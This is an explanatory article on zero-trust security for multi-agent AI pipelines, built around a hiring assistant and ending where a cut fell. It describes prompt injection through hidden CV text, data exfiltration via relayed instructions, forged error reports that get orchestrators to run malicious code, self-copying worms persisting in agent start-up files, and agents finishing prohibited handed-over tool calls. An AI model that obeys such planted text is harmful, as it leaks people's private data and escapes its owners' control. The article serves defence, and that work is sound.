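# Zero trust security inside pipelines of AI agents

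## What zero trust means when the components are language models

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every request from a user, device or program, even if the requester is inside the network or was approved earlier. Security engineers developed it for company networks and later extended it to cloud software. It is now also relevant to a newer kind of system, the pipeline of AI agents. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or an email program, and act on the results. A pipeline is a set of agents, often running on different models, that work on one task and pass text to one another along with material from databases and document stores.

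Text passed between agents makes zero trust difficult because the receiving agent may treat any sentence in it as an instruction, regardless of who wrote the sentence.

### A hiring assistant

For example, a recruiter might ask an AI hiring assistant to summarize the current applicants and send the summary to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An orchestrator, the agent that receives the request, divides it among three sub-agents.

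| Agent | Text that enters its input | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The recruiter's request, replies from the sub-agents | Call the three sub-agents |
| Document agent | The orchestrator's instruction, passages from CVs | Search the retrieval system that stores the CVs |
| SQL agent | The orchestrator's instruction, rows from the applicant database | Query the database |
| Notification agent | The orchestrator's instruction | Send email and Slack messages |

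The agents run on different models. The orchestrator uses a large, expensive one, while the document agent, which processes thousands of pages, uses a small, cheap one. The company cannot assume that all four models are equally resistant to attack.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a slightly smaller system of this shape, with an orchestrator, a SQL agent and a notification agent around a database of job applicants. LinkedIn uses a similar pipeline in its live hiring assistant, where a supervisor agent directs single-purpose agents for intake and sourcing, according to VentureBeat's *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents*.

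Strangers write much of what such a system reads. Applicants write the CVs and fill in the forms whose contents end up in the database.

### Instructions hidden in a CV

Suppose a job applicant uses a false name and adds an instruction to the CV, in white type on a white page, to email every candidate's details to the address at the top. A recruiter sees nothing odd, but the document agent receives the instruction with the rest of the extracted text. If any agent acts on it, the applicant has controlled part of the company's system. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a milder example, a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate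 for interview.

Some job applicants do hide text in their résumés, but it rarely contains commands. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ for text that a parser can extract but a human reader cannot see. About 1% contained text that had apparently been hidden on purpose. More than 90% of the hidden passages held only lists of skills or invented experience meant to get past a keyword filter, so fewer than about one résumé in a thousand contained a hidden command. Zhang and colleagues considered attackers who wanted an interview rather than a copy of the database, and how often anyone uses a résumé to steal data remains unknown.

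SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret that input as a command. The hiring assistant's SQL agent can use parameterised queries too, but the language model that drives it has no equivalent safeguard. According to David C, this is because a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process separates commands from data.

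Developers put markers in the text to show whether each part came from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train models to give those parts different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these markers affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five kinds of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. Then they gave it text that sounded like a user but sat inside tool-output markers, as an injected command does. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be the user's, so how the text sounded had more effect than its markers.

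The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. An attacker needed little skill to score highly, since the top 5% of wrappers all simply declared that the command came from the user.

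The models in these two tests had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may separate the roles better. In a separate test on six OpenAI models from 2025, plain injected commands mostly failed, with success rates of 0% to 2% on five of the six. When Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. A model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. Markers and role labels are worth having, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) seems right that they do not create a hard security boundary.

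### Zero trust as NIST defined it

Zero trust began as an answer to a different weakness: companies used to guard the edge of their network but let anyone inside move about freely, so an attacker who got past the edge could go from machine to machine. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security specialists, publicised the case against relying on the perimeter, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture*, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) ask designers to assume that an attacker is already present and that the company's own network deserves no more trust than anyone else's.

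Under the seven tenets of zero trust, an organisation treats every data source and computing service as a resource to protect, and secures all communication regardless of network location. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with only the privileges the task needs. Its access rules take into account the requester's current state and recent behaviour, and it monitors the condition of all its equipment. It authenticates and authorises each requester before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating afterwards. It also gathers as much information as it can about its systems and uses it to improve the rules.

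The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision. In one design from Rose and colleagues, an employee's laptop requests access to the human resources database. Software on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point, which evaluates it and, if it approves, sets up a channel to a gateway in front of the database. Any such gateway has an implicit trust zone behind it, where there are no further checks. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same screening. The zone should be as small as possible, so designers should place enforcement points as close to the resources as they can.

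In 2023 NIST adapted the scheme to cloud software, where one application consists of many small services that call one another and often move between machines. A network address identifies little in that setting. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, NIST's Special Publication 800-207A, therefore give each service an identity of its own in the form of a short-lived cryptographic credential. They call for five checks while the application runs:

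1. Encrypt the connection between the services.
2. Authenticate the service that makes the call.
3. Confirm that this service may call that one.
4. Authenticate the human user behind the request.
5. Confirm that this user may act on the resource in question.

Small proxy programs beside each service intercept its traffic and act as enforcement points. The proxies must be independent of the application's code, and no service should be able to bypass them. Firewall-style rules about network locations stay in place underneath. Chandramouli and Butcher acknowledge that rules can also apply to a message's payload or content, but leave these outside their scope.

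### Applying it to the hiring assistant

An agent fits the role of a cloud service fairly well, so the first steps in applying zero trust are easy. Each of the four agents gets an identity, and an enforcement point goes in front of the retrieval system, the database, the email server and Slack. When the recruiter asks for a summary to be sent to Julie, least privilege means that the SQL agent may read the applicant table but not change it, and that the notification agent may message Julie on Slack but not send any email. With those limits, the hidden line in the CV has no effect, even if the notification agent tries to obey it.

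Continuous verification means that the enforcement point checks each message when the agent tries to send it, even if the agent has already logged in. An agent needs this more than an ordinary service does because the next document it reads can change its behaviour mid-session. Microsegmentation, the division of a system into small zones, puts the document agent in a zone with the retrieval system and no route to the email server. If an attacker takes over the document agent through a CV, the blast radius, meaning everything the attacker could read, change or send from there, is limited to the CVs and whatever the agent's replies can trigger in the orchestrator.

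*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted zero trust to language models earlier, along similar lines, and went further. It proposes validating every message between models, every data request and every tool call. It also applies least privilege to ability, so that each request goes to a model with the minimum capability the request needs. The paper calls for formal verification of model outputs, which is reasonable for a database query but hard to picture for a paragraph about a candidate.

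Least privilege is also harder to specify for an agent than for a service. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs may change with the next sentence. If the recruiter now asks the assistant to email the shortlisted candidates, the notification agent needs email access after all, and the system has to work out the new permission while applicants' text is already in the agents' inputs. Leaving that decision to another language model is also risky. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit.

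### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

The recruiter's second request shows where zero trust fails to carry over to language models. Suppose the hidden line stays in the document agent's notes and the orchestrator includes it in the instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent writes to the shortlisted candidates, and it also sends everyone's details to the false applicant.

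That last email passes all five checks of SP 800-207A. Encryption protects the connection. The notification agent presents a genuine credential, and the company allows it to call the email service. The recruiter logged in properly and is allowed to see the candidates' details and send email.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this the hijacked authorised agent. Authentication stops an impostor, and authorisation stops a genuine agent from exceeding its rights, but a hijacked agent can act under its own identity and within its rights. Li and colleagues judge that establishing who is asking for access, and in what context, is "necessary but insufficient". They were writing about shared supercomputers, for which they built a behaviour monitor called AEGIS, but the judgement also applies to pipelines of AI agents.

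Rose and colleagues described part of this problem in 2020. They concede that an attacker with a real human resources employee's credentials and computer may still reach the employee database. They also warn that an attacker could trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform. They had in mind agents that manage network security and gave this threat only a short entry in their list, but it is the ordinary case in a pipeline of language models.

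Tighter delegation limits the loss without removing it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a threat model that suits pipelines, in which identities are authentic but an attacker may fully control the output of any agent's model. Under this model, a hijacked agent must not exceed its delegated authority, and each further delegation may only narrow that authority. A stolen credential must be useless elsewhere, and the company must be able to revoke authority promptly and trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation. The hiring assistant could meet all of these goals and still send the email, because the recruiter had authorized it to email candidates. Even a rule that restricts recipients to addresses in the applicant database would not stop the email, because the attacker is an applicant.

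An agent in this position is known in computer security as a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file and destroyed the billing information.

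Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file. The user would have to supply another for the debugging output, and a user who held none for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

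*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the problem for agents as a condition that software can test. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

as happens when an employee without access to salary records asks an agent that has such access to show them. Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's catches this, and the fifth check in SP 800-207A does exactly that. It does not catch the hidden line in the CV. There the authenticated user is the recruiter, whose pair is in R. The person without the right is the applicant, who never logged in and whom the request does not mention.

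Hardy's compiler received its two file names separately, so a programmer could rewrite it to use the proper authority for each. A language model, by contrast, receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's words as one stretch of text before it chooses an action. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies, and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. David C has more confidence in ordinary deterministic software around the model, which can limit what the model's output triggers.

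### A trust status for text

The five checks did not identify whose words lay behind the email. A pipeline needs to track the source of its text as well as the identity of its agents. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An applicant cannot query the database or send email from the company's account, so an agent that has just read an applicant's CV should not be able to either.

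Applied literally, the rule would stop the hiring assistant from working, because the orchestrator reads a summary derived from CVs and, with only an applicant's privileges, could not send anything to Julie. A finer version attaches the status to pieces of text instead of whole agents and records each piece's provenance, meaning the sources it derives from. A summary of CVs could then fill the body of a Slack message to Julie but could not determine who else receives a message.

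Agents would lose useful behaviour if they ignored every instruction they found in outside text, though that rule would be simpler. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which an agent must follow to use the tool. They distinguish a harmful injection from a useful change of course by the source of the text and the scope of the change, and they add that current agent systems make the source of an instruction hard to assess.

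The identity of the agent that delivers a text is a poor guide to whether the text can be trusted. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested orchestrators that saw an identity label on the replies they received. They acted on a risky reply in 72% of cases on average, even when a sub-agent contradicted it. Attesting the identities (proving them genuine) made the risky label more credible. The document agent's report on a CV can lead to the same mistake, because the agent's credential can be valid even when the applicant wrote some of the sentences in the report.

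Rose and colleagues say a policy decision point should base its decisions on the request, records about the requester and its device, the requirements of the resource, and intelligence about current threats. To stop the false applicant's email, the decision point in front of the email server would also need information on where the recipient's address and the message body came from. A rule could then allow a candidate's address to receive only that candidate's details.

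## Tracing how injected text spreads through a pipeline

To write a rule like that, a designer needs a map of the pipeline's text flows that shows every route by which an applicant's words could reach the notification agent.

### Drawing the channel map

A channel is any path by which text gets into an agent's input. Pipelines commonly have six: retrieved documents, tool outputs, tool descriptions, messages between agents, shared files and long-term memory. For each channel, the designer records who can write to it, which agent reads it, and what that agent can do. The table below does this for the hiring assistant, assuming the company has since added a shared shortlist file and a long-term memory of recruiters' preferences.

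| Channel | Who can write to it | Which agent reads it | What that agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs in the retrieval system | Any applicant | Document agent | Search CVs, reply to the orchestrator |
| Rows from the applicant database | Applicants (through the application form), recruiters | SQL agent | Query the database, reply to the orchestrator |
| Delivery reports | Slack, the company's mail server, recipients' mail servers | Notification agent | Send email and Slack messages |
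| Tool descriptions | The company's developers, the tools' suppliers | Every agent that has the tool | Whatever its tools allow |
| Replies from sub-agents | The three sub-agents | Orchestrator | Call any sub-agent |
| Instructions to sub-agents | Orchestrator | The three sub-agents | Search, query or send |
| Shortlist file | Document agent, SQL agent, recruiters | Orchestrator | Call any sub-agent |
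| Long-term memory | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, at the start of every session | Call any sub-agent |

The second column lists only direct writers, so it understates how many channels an applicant can influence. To find the indirect ones, the designer marks every channel an outsider can write to, then every agent that reads a marked channel, then every channel those agents write to, and repeats the last two steps until nothing new is marked. The document agent is marked because it reads the CVs, the orchestrator because it reads the document agent's replies, and the other two sub-agents because they read the orchestrator's instructions. Only the tool descriptions remain unmarked.

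Zha and Wang (2026) use the same cautious rule in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. Once a model has read untrusted text, they treat the model and everything it writes afterwards as contaminated, because there is no general way to tell whether the text influenced its decisions. For stored text, they also check whether the system loads it automatically, where it appears in the model's input, and whether a write comes before a read. They wrote a program that checks for these properties in source code, and it found 31 stores that an agent could write to and later read back in three open-source agent frameworks.

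A map drawn from design documents will miss unintended channels. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which separate test runs are supposed to be independent. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, put its containers on Docker's default shared network, and the researchers were able to place three freshly generated strings in one container and read all three from another. The same attempt failed on Harbor, which gives each session its own network. A company can run this check on its own pipeline with little effort.

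The arrangement of agents in a pipeline affects how often attacks succeed. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, 2026) compared 13 arrangements of roles, connections and memory on browser, desktop and coding tasks. Attack success rates differed by a factor of up to 3.8 between arrangements, with no loss of accuracy on legitimate tasks. Most multi-agent arrangements were more vulnerable than a single agent, and none was safest in every setting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, likewise warns that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on its models and roles. It also treats the list of agents as part of a system's security state, so the map of the pipeline needs redrawing whenever an agent joins.

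### Relay from one agent to the next

The marks show where an applicant's text could go, but finding out how often it gets there takes an experiment. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same pipeline as the hiring assistant. It connected an orchestrator to a notification agent and a SQL agent that queried an employee database. Any user could query one table. A second table held social security numbers, and the SQL agent could read it only when a privileged user was logged in. For anyone else, the agent could not even tell that the table existed, so an attacker could not get the numbers by asking for them.

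The attacker instead planted an instruction in the open table, in a field for department names. Later a privileged user asked something harmless, such as which department a colleague works in. The SQL agent read the planted text and used the privileged user's access to fetch the numbers. It passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them out, and the notification agent sent them to the attacker. The access control worked correctly throughout, since the logged-in user had the right to see the private table.

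Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only when the right data reached the right address. When the attacker did not know the database's layout, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once every 7 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked it once every 14 to 20 queries and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56, while o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Even at one leak in 500 queries, a company of 100 people who each ask one question a day would expect to lose the data within five days.

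The results for mixed models matter most to companies that, like the one in the example, use a small model for the bulk reading to save money. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the sub-agents, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the two models swapped, it succeeded at most once in 84 queries, and never in four of the six conditions. In the first setup, the weaker SQL agent had reworded the planted instruction, and the orchestrator did not treat the new wording as suspicious. A strong orchestrator therefore gives little protection when a weak model does the reading, as in the hiring assistant's document agent.

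Testing each agent on its own can also mislead. In a variant where the attacker wanted the private data copied into the open table, Claude Sonnet 4 never complied as a lone SQL agent, but under an orchestrator it complied once in 78 to 500 queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to attack under an orchestrator, so there is no simple way to correct the single-agent results.

### Takeover of the orchestrator's routing

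Relayed text can also change which agent acts next. An orchestrator usually chooses the next agent based on its sub-agents' status reports, such as a note that a file would not open. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can forge these reports. In the paper's experiments, a user asks the system to open a file or web page that contains a fake error message and a suggested workaround. The file agent accurately relays the message, and the orchestrator tries the workaround by calling the agent that runs code, which then starts the attacker's program.

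Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models from OpenAI and Google. They report that the systems ran code from a malicious web page in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator and averaged over models. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the per-model rates in the paper average somewhat higher. Ordinary injected commands succeeded far less often, in 0% to 1% of attempts.

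Refusals by individual agents did not stop the attack. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the program, but the file agent then wrote a harmful script with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. A fixed order of turns did not help either. In AutoGen's round-robin mode, where the orchestrator does not choose which agent acts next, the attack's average success rate was 58%.

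All four models date from 2024, so the rates are a weak guide to current models. The hiring assistant's orchestrator has the same weakness, though, because it also plans from unverified reports. The map limits the damage because none of the three sub-agents runs code, so a forged report can trigger only a search, a query or a message.

### Text that copies itself

Self-copying text spreads like a computer worm because it gets each agent that adopts it to pass it on, whereas an ordinary relayed instruction does its damage once. Researchers demonstrated this in simulations in 2024. Morris II spread among email assistants that retrieved past messages to help write new ones. Prompt Infection spread through messages between agents and, according to Triedman and colleagues, led to harmful actions in more than 80% of trials with GPT-4o. Agent Smith used a doctored image that passed from one agent's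 memory to another's as agents interacted in pairs.

In early attacks of this kind the memory system often did the copying, because it stored whatever came in word for word. Newer ones make the agent do it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads several text files into the model's prompt at the start of each session, and the agent can edit those files. The attack has three stages:

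1. Text from a shared chat channel persuades the agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own start-up file.
2. At the next session the agent reads the file as its owner's instructions and carries them out.
3. The agent passes the text on to other agents it meets in shared channels.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network, and all three stages succeeded in 63% of them. The success rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through add-on packages from OpenClaw's marketplace succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Allowing up to three attempts per target raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

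In a separate test of chains of up to five hops, injected text travelled 4.8 hops on average in packages, 4.1 in web pages and 3.0 in direct messages. An agent passes on a package or page by pointing to it, so the text stays intact. It rewrites a direct message at each hop, which makes the instructions vaguer and less commanding. This limits how far the text spreads, though an attacker can weaken the effect. Zha and Wang used language models to search for wording that still works after being summarized or paraphrased, and they report an improvement without giving rates.

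### Persistence in memory and start-up files

Once the text was in OpenClaw's start-up file, no agent ever removed it. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the text was still there in all 90. Restricting which shell commands the agents could run stopped the harmful commands, but 75% of the attacks still got into the start-up file and 70% still spread. Anyone who watched only for harmful commands would have missed these infections. Confining all tool use, including file edits, to a temporary container reduced the attacks' success rate to zero at every stage, because the changes disappeared with the container.

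In the pattern Zha and Wang describe, an agent writes attacker-influenced text to a store, and a model later reads that text and still has the power to do something risky. Each step is authorised, so permission checks miss the attack, as they missed the false applicant's email. In all three frameworks they tested, a single message infected a chain of three agents without any human action, and another chain crossed from one framework to another. Files of scheduled tasks suited the attack best because the agent rereads them regularly. In one framework, the infection persisted but could not spread when Zha and Wang disabled messaging, and it spread but did not persist when they disabled file writing.

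In the hiring assistant's map, only the orchestrator writes to long-term memory, but injected text can still get there through the orchestrator's summaries. If it summarises a session and includes a sentence from a false applicant's CV, that sentence enters every later session, including those of recruiters who never opened the CV.

### What makes an agent adopt the text

An agent that reads injected text does not always adopt it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that spread by persuasion, with each agent that adopts one urging it on others. They had six agents work on a coding project and infected one, which could only send messages. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread regardless of the model. A harmful one, the supremacy of AI over humans, spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen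 model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the infected agent could message only one other agent, because that agent then had to pass the idea on for it to reach the rest.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains in which agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. When the injected text was in the file that the system loads into every prompt, an agent infected its next partner 55% of the time. When it was in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never brought up the subject. Agents with a task spread the text less, often because they got distracted.

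In the same experiments, a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions warning about ideas that try to spread themselves cut infection to zero. The warning still worked after Papadopoulos and colleagues optimised the attack text against it, and some warned agents persuaded infected partners to clean up their files. Zhang and colleagues had much less success with warnings taken from the OpenClaw community. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and an explicit ban on editing configuration files at the request of messages, web pages or add-ons lowered it only to 37%.

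The two experiments differ in models, wording and route of infection, and nobody has isolated which of these matters. Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on their logs. The planted text often ended up in the same file as the warning, and the model treated both as equally authoritative and followed whichever was more specific. A warning takes only a paragraph and is worth adding, but a designer should not count it as a barrier when mapping how injected text can spread.

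An agent may also adopt a harmful plan because it arrives as work in progress. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios in which an agent has the tools to do something prohibited, such as releasing private medical data. They gave each model every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and a half-finished job in which an earlier agent had prepared the action and the new agent was told only to continue. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model carried out the action.

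| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Half-finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The most dangerous part of the inherited history was the pending tool call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's harm rate was 0% when it received the first quarter, half or three quarters of the history, and 85% when the history included the complete pending tool call. In a pipeline, a pending tool call passed from one agent to another therefore needs fresh authorisation more than reasoning does.

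The evidence is limited because each scenario ran only once per condition. A model modified to refuse less wrote the histories, so natural handovers may be less persuasive. Wu and colleagues measured a single handover, not a chain of them.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

Combining the map with these adoption rates gives an estimate of whether an infection will grow. Suppose each infected agent reaches n others, and each of those adopts the text and passes it on with probability p. One infected agent then infects n × p others on average, so the infection grows if n × p is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same condition in terms of contacts, with the infection growing if their number exceeds 1/p.

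A modest difference in how persuasive the text is can determine whether the infection dies out or keeps growing. With n = 4 and p = 0.2, each infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others, so successive rounds average 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 new infections. The total, counting the first agent, approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With p = 0.3, each infects an average of 1.2 others, and the tenth round adds about six infections, bringing the total to about 32.

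| n | p | n × p | Expected total infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Grows until uninfected agents run short |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Segmentation lowers n by removing channels from the map. In this example, cutting one contact in four lowers np from 1.2 to 0.9. Filtering lowers p, and a filter that catches a third of the attempts takes it from 0.3 to 0.2. Either change alone stops growth, and together they cut the expected total to 2.5. A strong attack needs fewer contacts to spread. At the 63% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, two contacts per agent are enough for growth, and at the 37% that remained under their strongest warning, three are enough.

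The model describes only average growth, and a small outbreak can die out by chance even when n × p is above 1. With n = 4 and p = 0.3, about 60% of outbreaks that start from one agent die out. The model also assumes that adoptions are independent, but agents built on the same language model tend to adopt the same injected text. For pipelines that mix language models, Wu and colleagues replace n × p with a matrix that has an entry for each pair of model types, and growth depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

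Here n is the number of agents an infected agent reaches before somebody cleans it up. Counting the connections on the map will often give too low a value. An agent that meets one new partner per session and stays infected for 20 sessions has n = 20, so the infection grows if p > 0.05. Persistence in memory therefore speeds up spread without adding any connections, and quick clean-up slows it.

The value of p is just as easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating it from a one-step test like theirs, because an agent may carry out a harmful action without passing the text on. OpenClaw's symptomless carriers passed the text on without carrying out the harmful action. Rates measured in a laboratory also may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues project that, with five contacts per agent and little clean-up, about 95% or more of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would end up infected,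 but this assumes that every agent is equally connected and equally exposed. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get their purely persuasive texts to spread in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no sign of a very successful one.

The epidemic threshold is the wrong measure of safety for a small pipeline. The hiring assistant has only four agents, and two relays, from the document agent to the orchestrator and then to the notification agent, are enough for the false applicant to get the candidates' details sent out. A designer of a small pipeline should instead look for the shortest path on the map from a stranger's text to a powerful tool. The threshold calculation is more useful for large groups of agents that share channels.

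### The cost of blocking spread

Agents that distrust one another's messages may also work together less well. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They slipped one agent an instruction that would cause an explosion if it reached the agent in charge of the robot. Without any defence, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs. Safety instructions raised this to about 87% or 88%. The researchers also tried "vaccines", which are false memories of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address. With these, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 83.3% of runs if the remembered response was a simple refusal, and in 90% if the agent also remembered alerting its colleagues.

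They then gave agents harmless but unusual instructions in 5,400 trials and counted how often the agents complied. The defences tended to reduce compliance, and for some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and willingness to follow an odd request only roughly measures teamwork. Still, a recruiter sometimes makes odd requests, and a test with only attacks and routine tasks would not show that agents had become less willing to follow them.

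Cutting channels also limits what the pipeline can do. The company could stop CV text from reaching the orchestrator by removing the document agent's replies, but then the assistant could not summarise any applicants.

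## Giving each agent an identity and passing authority along a chain

The channels that stay open carry requests as well as text. Before the database or Slack acts on a request, an enforcement point has to establish which agent sent it and on whose authority.

### How an agent proves who it is

Agents can prove their identity with the same methods as cloud services. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) build on these methods in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent would have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties a cryptographic key to that identifier.

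Their main example is SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs. A SPIFFE identifier combines the company's domain with a path, such as hiring/notification-agent. SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, issues the credentials in five steps:

1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that whatever runs from a certain container image under a certain service account is the notification agent.
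2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on.
3. The notification agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system and the container platform what this program is, and compares the answer with the registered rules.
4. If they match, the helper creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The server signs a certificate that links the public key to the agent's identifier, and the helper gives the agent the certificate and both keys.
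5. The certificate expires after an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before then.

The agent can now use mutual TLS, a stricter form of the encryption that protects ordinary websites. Both sides show a certificate, instead of only the server, and each signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, so someone who steals only the certificate can't impersonate its owner. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another, so the new connection no longer identifies the original caller. Agents behind such equipment also need to sign each request.

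SPIRE identifies a program, though, and many agent frameworks run the orchestrator and its sub-agents inside a single program, so all of them would get the same certificate. The hiring assistant's four agents have to run as separate programs to get separate identities.

Developers often skip these steps and give every agent the same API key, a fixed password for software. If the four agents share a key to the applicant database, the log shows only the key, so nobody can tell which agent ran a query. The company also cannot cut off a hijacked agent without cutting off the other three. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based on public comments about agent identity, warns that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern. They would also keep every credential out of the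 language model's reach, since injected text could cause the model to reveal it.

### Impersonation and token exchange

A certificate proves to the database that the SQL agent is calling, but not that a recruiter asked it to. The simplest way to add the recruiter's authority is impersonation, in which each agent in the chain presents the recruiter's own login token. Every agent then has all the recruiter's rights, and if the notification agent emails the false applicant, the log records the recruiter as the sender.

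OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has an extension called token exchange that avoids this, published by the IETF as RFC 8693 in 2020. An agent sends the authorisation server the token it received and proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token that still names the recruiter as the subject and adds the agent as the actor. If another agent then exchanges that token, the new one lists both agents.

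Suppose the recruiter asks at 9:00 for the summary to go to Julie. With a sensible policy on the authorisation server, the tokens would look like this:

| Presented by | Presented to | Actors, latest first | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's browser | Orchestrator | None | Search CVs, read applicant table, message Julie on Slack | 9:30 |
| Orchestrator | Document agent | Orchestrator | Search CVs | 9:15 |
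| Document agent | Retrieval system | Document agent, orchestrator | Search CVs | 9:05 |
| Orchestrator | SQL agent | Orchestrator | Read applicant table | 9:15 |
| SQL agent | Applicant database | SQL agent, orchestrator | Read applicant table | 9:05 |
| Orchestrator | Notification agent | Orchestrator | Message Julie on Slack | 9:15 |
| Notification agent | Slack gateway | Notification agent, orchestrator | Message Julie on Slack | 9:10 |

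The last token, with its expiry written as a clock time for readability, contains:

```
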